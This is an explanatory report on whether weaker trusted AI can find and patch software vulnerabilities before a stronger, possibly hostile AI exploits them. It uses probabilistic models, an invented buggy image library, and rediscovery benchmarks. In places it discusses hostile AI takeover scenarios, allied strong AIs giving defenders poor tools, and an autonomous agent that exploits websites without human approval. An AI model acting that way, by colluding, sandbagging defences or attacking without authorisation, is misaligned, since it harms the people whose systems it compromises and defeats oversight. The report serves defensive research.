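# Whether weaker AI can secure code against a stronger AI's search for vulnerabilities

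## What it would mean for a weaker AI to secure code

Some errors in computer programs let an outsider make the program do things its owner forbids, such as handing over private records or running the outsider's commands. Such an error is called a vulnerability, or flaw for short. Specialists have searched for flaws by hand and with automatic tools for decades, and AI systems built on large language models have done so too since about 2024. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it to break in, and a defender who finds it first can repair the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, and says the answer will probably depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

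The question gets harder when the two sides have different AIs. Suppose an AI far better at finding flaws than anything else turned hostile. Could people have secured their software beforehand with a weaker AI they had reason to trust? If so, early work and spending would remove much of the danger. Otherwise, everything that runs on software would depend on whichever AI was strongest at the time behaving well.

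In July 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagreed about whether weaker AIs could defend against a stronger one. Buterin had written an essay responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote in which one branch ends with a hostile AI killing almost everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder will find plenty of bugs in the short term. But he thinks that if good bug finders are openly available, developers will run them on each new version and fix the bugs they find before release, so defence will win in the end. Kokotajlo, writing about countermeasures in general rather than code, fears that defending AIs six months behind a hostile superintelligence would lose, partly because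 the stronger system might think of a strategy the weaker ones had missed. Tom Davidson replied under the same post that a six-month lag seems fine, because physical infrastructure takes many years to roll out. This is less reassuring for software, because an attack program can be copied without building new infrastructure.

Defenders would use a weaker AI because the stronger one is the one they are worried about. Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, observes that in the scenario all the best AIs are allied with one another, so people who asked them for defensive tools might get poor ones or none. The hostile AI does not have to be superhuman at everything. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a threat from AI that is superhuman at hacking but roughly human at long-term planning, without deep strategic foresight.

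### The life of a flaw

Lantern is an invented example of a free library (code that other programs borrow) for reading image files. On 1 March 2024, one of its maintainers adds support for captions. The new code sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a caption, reads the caption's length from the file, and copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. A file that gives the caption's length as 4,000 bytes will overwrite 3,744 bytes of neighbouring memory, and whoever made the file decides what goes there. A hospital runs Lantern on the server that displays its patients' scans, so that server now has the flaw too.

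Nobody notices the flaw for almost two years, which is not unusual. Heartbleed, a real flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, went undiscovered in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years, until spring 2014, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

On 10 January 2026 a security team finds the caption flaw. It may have used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for failures, or an AI agent, which is a model inside a harness. The harness is the set of tools, prompts and control program that lets the model open files, run code and act on the results. The team produces a proof of concept, an image file that crashes Lantern and so shows that the flaw is real. The crash is not yet an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to cause harm or gain access. An exploit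 for Lantern would be a file whose surplus bytes make the hospital's server carry out the sender's instructions. Exploits for memory errors like this one can be hard to write because they require careful control over how the program lays out its memory, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Defenders also write exploits, to test whether a repair works.

The team reports the flaw to Lantern's maintainers on 12 January. The maintainers have many such reports and must triage them, which means discarding duplicates and false alarms and ranking the rest by severity. The caption flaw is real and severe, and it eventually receives a CVE, the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. By 20 January the maintainers have a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. They could easily have written a bad patch, such as one that made Lantern reject any caption of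 4,000 bytes or more. That would have blocked the team's test file, but a file claiming 3,999 bytes would have done nearly the same damage. CSET describes this common mistake as patching the exploit. The correct patch compares the claimed length with the space available.

The maintainers release the repaired version on 2 February. Until then the flaw was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. It is now an N-day, which means a fix is public but not everyone has installed it. Releasing the fix also helps attackers. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare the old and new versions, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is. The hospital tests the new version before installing it on 15 March, because it does not want an update to break a machine that doctors rely on.

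The hospital's risk depends on the exposure window, the time between an attacker becoming able to find the flaw and the hospital installing the fix. If the attacker's AI became good enough to find the flaw on 1 December 2025, the window lasts 104 days. The defenders found the flaw after the first 40 days, and a better AI could have found it sooner. Reporting, repairing, releasing and installing took the other 64 days, and these steps would still have been necessary if the defenders' AI had been as good at searching as the attacker's. If the attacker's AI instead became good enough on 1 May 2026, there is no exposure window, however much better it is than the hospital's AI, because the hospital has already installed the fix.

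The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* describes PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The vulnerable code had gone unnoticed for over ten years. A cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit it on 17 October 2026, four days before PHP's developers released their patch.

### What "weaker" can mean

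The defender's model may be less capable than the attacker's. In that case, when both models examine the caption code, the attacker's model finds the missing check, while the defender's model fails to find it even after many attempts.

The two sides may instead have the same model but different search budgets, meaning the tokens (the fragments of text that models process), computing time or money that each can use to search. The defender could then, in principle, find any flaw that the attacker could. But if the attacker can go over every file in Lantern a hundred times and the maintainers can go over only a tenth of them once, the maintainers may never check the caption code.

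The defender may instead get the same ability later, and the length of that delay is the capability lag. For instance, a defender who trusts only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may have to wait until one of them catches up with the attacker's model. That model will then find the caption flaw easily, but the hospital may already have lost its records.

Gaps in budget, time and ability overlap. A model that is six months behind is also less able, and how much less depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lag alarms Kokotajlo because he places it in the middle of an explosion of progress. But the gaps have different remedies. Defenders can close a gap in budget with more money and a lag by waiting, provided that the attacker does not strike first. Early access (letting defenders use a stronger model before attackers have its equal) can even put them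 ahead. A gap in ability is harder to close, unless a weaker model can make up for less skill with more attempts. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that an AI agent has to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope and sophistication to be useful. Money can largely buy speed and scale, but differences in sophistication make it hard to judge how a weaker model would fare against a stronger one.

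### What "secure" can mean

On the strictest standard, secure code has no flaws. CSET points out that no algorithm can check this for every possible program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such an algorithm for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, including "can never reach an exploitable state". The limit applies to strong and weak AI alike, but proving a particular program safe might still be possible. Buterin argues that human intentions are complicated, so even code proven to meet its specification can do something its owner never wanted.

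A more modest standard is that the attacker finds no flaw in the time available. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, from April 2026, describes a similar standard. It calls vulnerability-free code an impossible goal but says that code could be "without any easily findable vulnerabilities". What is easily findable depends on the attacker, so the same version of Lantern can meet this standard in March and fail it in September because a better model has come out.

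The most lenient standard allows flaws that the attacker finds, so long as none leads to serious harm. Buterin is optimistic largely about meeting this standard. He expects people to go on shipping buggy software wherever security is not critical, and asks only whether an attacker could take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". The record so far is somewhat encouraging. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a reprinted Bloomberg editorial, cites a Google report on the first half of 2026, which found that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws discovered. But that figure reflects what human criminals had the time and motive to do, and a hostile AI with labour to spare might exploit many more. An attacker can also chain several minor flaws into one serious break-in, so rating each flaw by itself is not enough.

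The three standards can be stated with sets. Let *F* be all the flaws in a program, *A* those the attacker finds before some date, and *D* those the defender has removed in time. The strict standard requires *D* to contain all of *F*, while the modest one requires it to contain only all of *A*. The lenient standard allows some of *A* to lie outside *D* if those flaws cannot do serious damage, alone or in combination. A defender who removes 95 of 100 flaws therefore fails the modest standard if the attacker finds one of the remaining five. Removing only ten is enough to meet it if those ten include every flaw the attacker finds. The defender's success thus depends heavily on rediscovery, in which one searcher independently finds a flaw that another has already found.

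### What each side has in its favour

The defender usually has the source code, the text programmers write. Someone attacking a commercial product often has only the shipped version, which is harder to search. Schneier on Security expects this advantage to fade as AI gets better at analysing shipped products, and it never existed for open-source software like Lantern. The defender's right to change the code is a bigger advantage. Once a patch is installed, no attacker can use that flaw again, however strong the attacker is. The maintainers can also delete the caption feature, which removes any other flaws in it, including those nobody has found. They also have the first chance to search, since they could have checked the caption code on the day they wrote it, before any hospital ran it.

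The usual counterargument, made in an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), is that an attacker needs only one critical flaw, while defenders who want a guarantee must find and fix all of them. The attacker also chooses where to look, and can ignore a hospital's well-kept server in favour of a forgotten device that no one updates. A flaw in shared code works against many targets, so the attacker can spread the cost of finding it across them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) collects further claims from the literature that defenders patch slowly and at high cost and must keep their systems running throughout, while attackers can tolerate failure and rerun an unreliable AI until one attempt works. Attackers can also use AI tools without checking their quality, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt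 such tools because they lack standard ways to check them.

The one-against-all argument is weaker than it seems because it assumes the strict standard and assumes that one flaw is enough to do the damage. Under the modest standard, the defender has to remove only the flaws that this attacker would find in time. According to CSET, most of the flaws that people discover each year are variants of known patterns, so a weaker model might recognise them. And one flaw may not be enough if a second barrier stands behind the first. *Cybersecurity AI* denies that offence will inevitably have the advantage, and calls for paired experiments with realistic patching delays to settle questions that risk models alone cannot.

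### From 2016 to 2026

Machines first competed this way in public in 2016, in the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had announced the contest in 2013 and put about $55 million into it, according to eWeek. DARPA's *CGC* describes the design. Over 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August. Their systems played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and no human could intervene. The organisers had written new programs with hidden flaws and supplied them as binaries, the machine code that a computer runs, without the source code. Each system had to find the flaws, produce repaired replacements and attack its rivals' copies before the rivals repaired them. It earned points for protecting its own machines, finding vulnerabilities and keeping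 the software working.

That last condition mattered in practice. MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws* reports that one system, Rubeus, deployed a patch that worked but took computing power away from other programs on the same machine. The winner, Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, crashed and for a time could not patch or probe. Another entrant, Jima, found and fixed a flaw that the organisers had put in by accident. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, claimed that it had proved the principle of defence at machine speed. That seems fair for small custom-made programs and opponents of roughly equal strength.

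Immediately afterwards, Mayhem played an uneven match against the best human teams at the DEF CON hacking contest. Walker told DARPA (2016) that any finish except last place "would be shocking". In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, members of Mayhem's team recall that it did badly against the humans, though it was not always in last place. They also describe faults in the set-up, and one says he still does not know how Mayhem would have done on equal terms.

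DARPA returned to the idea with the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, which *SoK* (2026) calls a spiritual successor and which used open-source software instead of the custom binaries. Some of the first bug-finding agents built on large language models competed among 42 teams in its August 2024 semifinal, according to Virtualization Review's *AIxCC Find and Fix Flaws in Software Automatically* (2025). On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that the model was so good at finding flaws that the company released it only to a small group of partners. Anthropic's Project Glasswing put the model to defensive use. By November, attackers had their own agents. Hindustan Times reports that Google's researchers found one that compared website software before and after each security fix, wrote an exploit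 and used it against sites still running the old version, with no human approving the attack.

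## Mathematical models of attacker and defender searching the same code

Whether a defender removes the flaws an attacker will find depends partly on how hard each side looks and how likely they are to find the same flaws. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson modelled this with an imaginary large product containing 1,000,000 bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find it. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests the product for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and reports from allies, which together give him the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

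In a year Paddy can expect to find one bug (a million bugs times a thousand hours, divided by a billion). Brian can expect to find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10% here, but Brian would need ten times the hours for that.) Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and still probably loses because, as Anderson puts it, "different testers find different bugs".

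Anderson considers what could reduce Brian's disadvantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but together they still do far less work than Brian. It would help Brian more to remove many bugs with one repair, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) that rules out a whole type of memory error. He could also shrink the part of the system that security depends on until he can find every bug in it.

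### Why easier searching helps both sides

All the bugs in that example are equally hard to find, but in real software some turn up in minutes and others take centuries. Anderson allowed for this in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), which he later expanded as *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*. He asked whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders, but his argument applies to anything that makes flaws easier or harder to find.

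Suppose that a random test triggers flaw number *i* with a small probability *r*ᵢ. The chance that the flaw is still undetected after *t* tests is then e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*), which falls quickly for common flaws and very slowly for rare ones. If testers fix each flaw as soon as they find it, the chance that the next test triggers some remaining flaw is

failure rate = Σ *r*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code, and is lower for better code. (Anderson's main text omits the first *r*ᵢ, but the derivation in his appendix includes it.)

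The approximation holds because most of the remaining risk comes from flaws whose *r*ᵢ is near 1/*t*. Testers have already found nearly all the more common flaws, and much rarer ones rarely cause failures. Anderson argues that well-tested software tends towards a distribution in which the density of flaws is proportional to 1/*r*, so about as many flaws show up once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. The sum for this distribution is *K*/*t*. If *K* is 2, 10,000 hours of testing produce software that fails about once every 5,000 hours, and it takes another 10,000 hours of testing to double the time between failures. This fits a rule that engineers already knew from IBM's mainframes, that software must go through at least 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

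Suppose every flaw becomes λ times harder to find, for example because the source code is secret. An attacker facing the same flaws as before would succeed only 1/λ as often. The defenders' testers are slowed too, so in *t* hours they find only what they would otherwise have found in *t*/λ hours, and they leave more flaws behind. The attacker's success rate is therefore (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ), which equals *K*/*t*, as before, because λ cancels. It also cancels when λ is less than one, as it would be if both sides got an AI that made flaws easier to find.

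The cancellation takes time because software already in use was tested before flaws became easier to find. Say defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours when a tool arrives that makes every flaw ten times easier to find. The attacker's success rate immediately rises tenfold. To bring it back down, the defenders must test for another 9,000 hours with the new tool. AI makes those hours cheaper, but somebody still has to pay for them and fix the flaws found. Anderson notes that, for open source code, reliability returns to its old level fairly soon, but only after the maker has repaired many more bugs.

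The λs also don't cancel if they differ. If the defender's AI finds every flaw at a tenth of the attacker's rate, the attacker succeeds at a rate of 10*K*/*t* instead of *K*/*t*. Under Anderson's assumptions, the weaker AI is only slower at finding flaws, so the defender can make up the difference by paying to test for ten times as long.

Those assumptions are that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that testers come across them at random, and that someone fixes each one at once. Anderson does not think these assumptions hold in practice. He reports that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. A more serious problem for a weaker AI is that, as he says is well known, one person can test software until it seems very reliable, only for a second tester to find several bugs quickly. The first tester's extra hours evidently improved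 reliability less than the formula implies. Anderson's comparison of Windows and Linux also fits the model badly. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, which under the model should have made it 10 to 20 times as reliable, but each system had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. He suggests that differences in code quality and in the effectiveness of testing explain the discrepancy.

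### What happens when both sides search more

If AI multiplies both men's hours by the same factor, Brian still does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy, but the number of bugs that Paddy finds and Brian misses first rises and then falls. At a factor of 100, Paddy finds about 100 bugs a year. Brian, working a billion hours, finds 63% of all the bugs, so Paddy has about 37 that Brian has missed, up from 1 before the increase. At a factor of 1,000, Paddy finds about 1,000 bugs, but Brian finds all except about 45 of the million. The chance that Paddy has found even one of those 45 is less than 5%.

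Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, call this pattern OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model is simpler than Anderson's. A system has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort is *a* and the defender's is *d*, and one unit of effort buys one expected discovery until there is nothing left to find. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is

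min(*N*, *a*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *d*)) / *N*

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also ask how much effort the attacker needs to expect to find one zero-day. When the defender has found five of the ten flaws, the attacker needs two units of effort. When the defender has found nine, the attacker needs ten units. If the defender has found more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

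When both sides put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can exploit those the defender missed. As the defender finds more of the flaws, fewer are left to exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this to two facts: the attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and an unchanging system has only a finite number of them. But the defender must be able to cover every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could achieve similar coverage against missiles, because interceptors packed closely enough to block every path would get in each other's way. They conclude that more missiles on both sides would probably just favour the attacker.

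The formula can also describe two sides with unequal effort. If the code has 100 flaws and the defender makes a quarter of the attacker's effort, the defender has found 25 by the time the attacker has found all 100, which leaves 75 zero-days. If both continue, the defender eventually finds those too, though the code stays exposed for longer than it would with equal effort. This happens because the model measures effort in expected discoveries and has both sides draw at random from the same flaws. It therefore assumes equal skill, in the sense that the defender can find any flaw the attacker can, even when their efforts are very unequal.

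Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear and that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. They report that allowing for correlation or diminishing returns does not change the basic pattern, and that more correlation helps the defender. Highly optimised tools might well overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do. The assumption that no new flaws appear matters more to the result. They say defence wins decisively in the long run only if defenders find most of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

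### Searchers that run dry

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a companion to a CSET report of the same name, let one kind of searcher run out of things to find while another carries on. They model the number of new flaws found per week as

*R* = *C* *t*^(−α)

where *C* is roughly the starting rate and α measures how quickly discoveries dry up. If α is above one, the total approaches a ceiling however long the search lasts. If it is below one, the total grows without limit. That cannot be literally true of a finite program, but Lohn and Jackson see no sign yet of human searchers reaching the end.

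Lohn and Jackson take their values from earlier studies. For simple fuzzers, α was between 2 and 4, depending on the software. For people taking part in a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, it was about 0.4. The fuzzers start much faster, with *C* estimated at 85.5 for a fuzzer testing the video software FFmpeg and at about 6 for the people. With an α of 3, which reproduces their estimate of *C*, the fuzzer finds 36 bugs in 18 days and never gets past about 43. The people find around 10 flaws in the first week, overtake the fuzzer within four months, and reach about 107 after a year and 426 after ten. Many of the fuzzer's bugs would be of no use to an attacker, so the comparison makes the fuzzer look more effective than it is.

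Lohn and Jackson call a searcher with a low α creative. CSET concludes that tools that only speed up the search help defence, because developers can use them before release to remove most of the flaws such tools can find. More creative tools may do more harm than good, because they keep finding flaws for years after the software is in use, and each flaw gives attackers a new opportunity. CSET therefore recommends making tools faster rather than more creative.

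That advice makes sense only if attackers do not get creative tools from somewhere else. If they do, a defender with a fast but uncreative tool can run it until it finds nothing more and still face attackers who are finding new flaws. More computing time would then barely help the defender, whereas in Anderson's model ten times the testing makes up for having a tenth of the skill. Still, the figures do not show that a searcher must be brilliant to be creative. The bug bounty's α of 0.4 describes a crowd, which may keep finding flaws because its members differ. A defender might be able to copy that with several weaker AIs that look for different things.

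### A thousand flaws

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on whether there are flaws the defender cannot find. A program has 1,000 flaws. The attacker finds each with probability 5% and the defender finds each with probability 50%, independently. On average, the attacker finds 50 flaws, including 25 that the defender has missed and the attacker can use.

To bring that number below one, the defender has to find more than 98% of all the flaws. At exactly 98%, there is still about a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one. To cut the chance to 5%, the defender must find about 99.9%. But if the defender can search repeatedly, and each pass finds half of the remaining flaws, it needs only six passes to reach the first target and ten to reach the second.

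In this version of the model, some flaws are harder to find than others. The attacker still has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, but the defender's AI can never find the hardest 100. On each pass, it finds half of those that remain among the other 900. The table gives the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses.

| Defender's passes | All 1,000 within reach | Hardest 100 out of reach |
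|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.04 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 5.00 |

After one pass, the two defenders look almost the same. After ten passes, one is nearly safe. The other has found 90% of the flaws and finds hardly anything new on each search, so it might reasonably think it has finished. Yet the chance that the attacker has found at least one of the hardest 100 flaws is over 99%. If the attacker also keeps searching, with a fresh 5% chance of finding each of those flaws on every pass, it will have found about 64 of them after twenty passes.

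The order in which flaws are found can also help the defender. If both sides find the easiest flaws first, an attacker who finds 5% has the 50 easiest, and a defender who finds 50% has removed all of them. The attacker is left with no usable flaws, compared with 25 when the finds were independent. So a weaker AI could protect very well against a stronger one that has searched only briefly, or against criminals who stop at the first flaw that works. It does badly against an attacker who keeps searching and reaches flaws that the weaker AI can't find.

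### When a finite list of flaws runs out

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that under certain conditions a defender who keeps searching will eventually resolve every possible attack on a finite list. The paper mainly concerns attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards, but the proof works for any finite list, including the flaws in a program. It assumes that in every round, each unresolved attack has at least a fixed nonzero chance ε of being discovered, whatever happened in earlier rounds. It also assumes that the defender repairs everything discovered in one round by the next, and that later changes never undo a repair.

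A single attack survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*. With *N* attacks, the probability that any survives is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. The defender therefore removes them all with probability 1, in an expected number of rounds of at most *N*/ε. For 1,000 attacks and an ε of 5%, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none remain.

A weaker searcher is most likely to break the condition about ε. That number has to hold for the hardest flaw on the list, and after any number of failures, so finding the average flaw easily is not enough. An AI that overlooks the missing length check in Lantern because it misunderstands how the code uses memory may make the same mistake every time, in which case running it again does not help. If even one flaw has no chance of discovery, the theorem does not apply, and that flaw can survive forever.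 Poor repairs would break the other two conditions.

The condition is easy to satisfy in a way that has no practical value. If a flaw in Lantern appears only when a file contains one particular eight-byte value, a fuzzer that guesses at random has about one chance in 18 quintillion of hitting it on each try. Under the theorem, the fuzzer will eventually find the flaw because that chance is above zero, but at a million tries a second it would take over 500,000 years on average. In the example with 1,000 flaws, lowering ε from 5% to 0.01% raises the number of rounds needed for 99% confidence from 231 to about 115,000. The difference between a tiny chance and no chance of finding a flaw matters only if it is practical to run the weaker AI that many times.

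In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender can discover flaws through real attacks as well as its own tests. Even a very weak defender therefore has some chance of learning about flaws it could never find itself, because the attacker may reveal them by using them. This helps if the defender, such as a hospital, can recover from the attack, but not if the first attack is decisive. Majumdar and Chavan also consider lists of attacks that grow forever. The defender can then eventually deal with each attack but still have others left at any given time. Much the same is true of a program that gains new features every month.

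### Whether flaws do run out

All this matters less if programs have so many flaws that searching barely reduces the number. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that this might be so. He looked at the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in particular releases of software, which should fall if searching and fixing were using up the supply. He could not rule out that the rate stayed constant over long periods, but he did not show that it did. He also cites a study by Chou and colleagues in which ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel lasted 1.8 years on average, though he found much slower decay in Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1.

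His doubts led him to question whether defenders should report flaws at all. Publishing a fix tells every attacker about the flaw, at a cost *C*pub in break-ins on machines that have not yet installed it. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, with probability *p*. That attacker's private use of it then costs *C*priv, and the public cost follows once the flaw comes out. Reporting is worthwhile only if

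*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If private use does a quarter as much damage as public use, *p* has to be above 80%. Rescorla deliberately favoured reporting in this calculation by assuming that only attackers rediscover flaws. AI could change the answer a great deal. An attacker who can search all widely used code makes *p* much larger, and faster installation of fixes makes *C*pub smaller, both of which are reasons to find and report more flaws.

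Evidence on the other side came from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found that its vulnerabilities were running out. Ozment later added a note directing readers instead to the trend in *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper he wrote with Stuart Schechter using more data, which shows a later and slower decline. The two sides were therefore closer than their titles suggest. One thought searching might have no measurable effect, and the other measured a slow effect in such a carefully maintained system. Neither observed anything like the amount of searching that AI makes possible. Vulnerabilities that run out slowly when a few hundred people search for them could run out quickly under a thousand times the effort.

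Rescorla's calculation also depends on how often two people find the same flaw. He assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. In the 2004 mailing list thread *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not received enough study.

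Later estimates varied widely. The security researcher Katie Moussouris gave figures of 9% and 0.8% for the overlap between what attackers and defenders find. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this the most sophisticated analysis then available, though not conclusive. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records for browsers and other widely used software in the Harvard study *Taking Stock*, and estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year. Some of the difference may arise because people who stockpile exploits have reason to keep the ones they expect nobody else to find.

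If attackers and defenders find flaws independently, the share of an attacker's flaws that defenders also find is the same as the share of all flaws that defenders have found. Even the Harvard figure would then mean that defenders had found only a fifth of all flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by two equal sides begins to favour defence only when defenders have found half, so better AI on both sides would at first help attackers.

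But low overlap has more than one possible cause. The code may have held so many flaws that equally skilled people seldom found the same ones, in which case a defender could catch up by searching much more. Or some people may have been able to see flaws that others could not, in which case more searching by the weaker side would change little. It is hard to tell from records of human finds which cause applies, because nobody knows how hard each person searched. An experimenter can give two AI models the same code and set the search budget.

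## How far the findings of weaker and stronger models overlap

To test rediscovery, an experimenter takes flaws that somebody has already found, gives another model the code from before the repair, and counts how many of the flaws it finds. The model should get credit only if it names the same root cause. If it reads Lantern's caption code and reports a missing check on the image's width, it may have found a real flaw, but it has not rediscovered the caption flaw.

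Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, ran such a test on 95 CVEs in eight open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the medical records system OpenEMR. The researchers all worked for or had ties to AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding flaws, and AISLE's own analyser had found all 95. They gave each model a vulnerable version of the project and told it which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code, but withheld the CVE, the description of the flaw and the fix. A larger model then judged the answers without being told which model had written them. A report counted only if it named the same path through the code, root cause, condition for an attack and impact as the known flaw.

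The test covered ten small or cheap models and 95 flaws. Five were open-weight models that use 3 to 13 billion parameters at a time, and the others were low-priced commercial models from OpenAI and Google. For each flaw, every model made four passes over the files, then four more with a short security briefing on the code. The briefing changed the totals only a little. In four passes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna found the most flaws, 65, and Mistral Small 4 found the fewest, 38. Together, the ten models found 84 flaws in the runs with the briefing and 85 across all runs.

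The results depended heavily on the programming language. The table covers the runs with the briefing.

| Language | Flaws | Median model | Best model | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 92% |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 80% |

The type of flaw does not explain this pattern. Flaws in logins and permissions occur in all three languages, but on average 8.1 of the ten models found each one in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. Simecek and colleagues guess that this is because in JavaScript and PHP, the point where untrusted data enters is usually visible in the files the model is reading, whereas the C flaws depend on conditions that build up over many function calls. Nine of the eleven flaws that no model found were in C, including subtle errors in how curl, a widely used data-transfer program, tracks certificate checks.

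The test was easier than a real search in several ways. The models were told which files to read, which removed most of the search, since a real project can have thousands of files. The CVEs were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The choice of flaws is the most important limitation when judging a weaker defender. AISLE's analyser had found every flaw on the list, and the test used a simplified scanner modelled on AISLE's published design. A flaw that only a much stronger AI could find would probably not be on the list.

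### Flaws linked to Mythos

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six flaws that public patches link to Claude Mythos Preview. All six were in operating systems or video software written in C. They gave each model the file containing each flaw and let it try three times.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of the six flaws, succeeding in five of its 18 attempts. It also found a third while looking for a different flaw in the same file, but that find did not count. Claude Opus 4.7 found one flaw, once. The open-weight model Kimi K2 found none, although it proposed a flaw for every file it read.

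GPT-5.5 found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system every time. That flaw is much like the one in Lantern, except that the code copies a credential instead of a caption. No model found the flaw in FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder, where the number 65,535 marks an empty entry in a table. In a video with enough slices (sections of a picture), an ordinary counter also reaches 65,535, and the program then treats a real slice as an empty entry. Each line looks harmless on its own, so a model has to connect code in different places to see the problem. In most failed attempts, the model settled early on another plausible error in the same file.

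These results may understate what the models could do. Each agent submitted only one finding per file, so an early wrong guess used up the attempt, while the scanner in HoF-Bench could report five findings per pass. Each stage was also limited to 15 minutes and 30 tool calls. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is especially doubtful because the paper's methods section identifies the model as claude-opus-4-20250514, which suggests a model from May 2025. Anthropic had also picked several of these flaws to demonstrate Mythos's abilities, so they are probably harder to find than most of the flaws Mythos found.

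### What isolating the code does

In April 2026, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, had reported a far better result for small models on two of the same flaws in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight cheap models only the FreeBSD function that contains the credential flaw, with some explanation of what the function does, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

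The weaker models did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, in code that tracks which parts of a network message have arrived. To find it, a model has to notice that the code can compare two sequence numbers incorrectly when they are very far apart. One model explained the whole flaw, another explained part of it, and a third, Qwen3 32B, called the code robust. Fort nonetheless concluded that the advantage in this work comes more from the system around the model than from the model itself.

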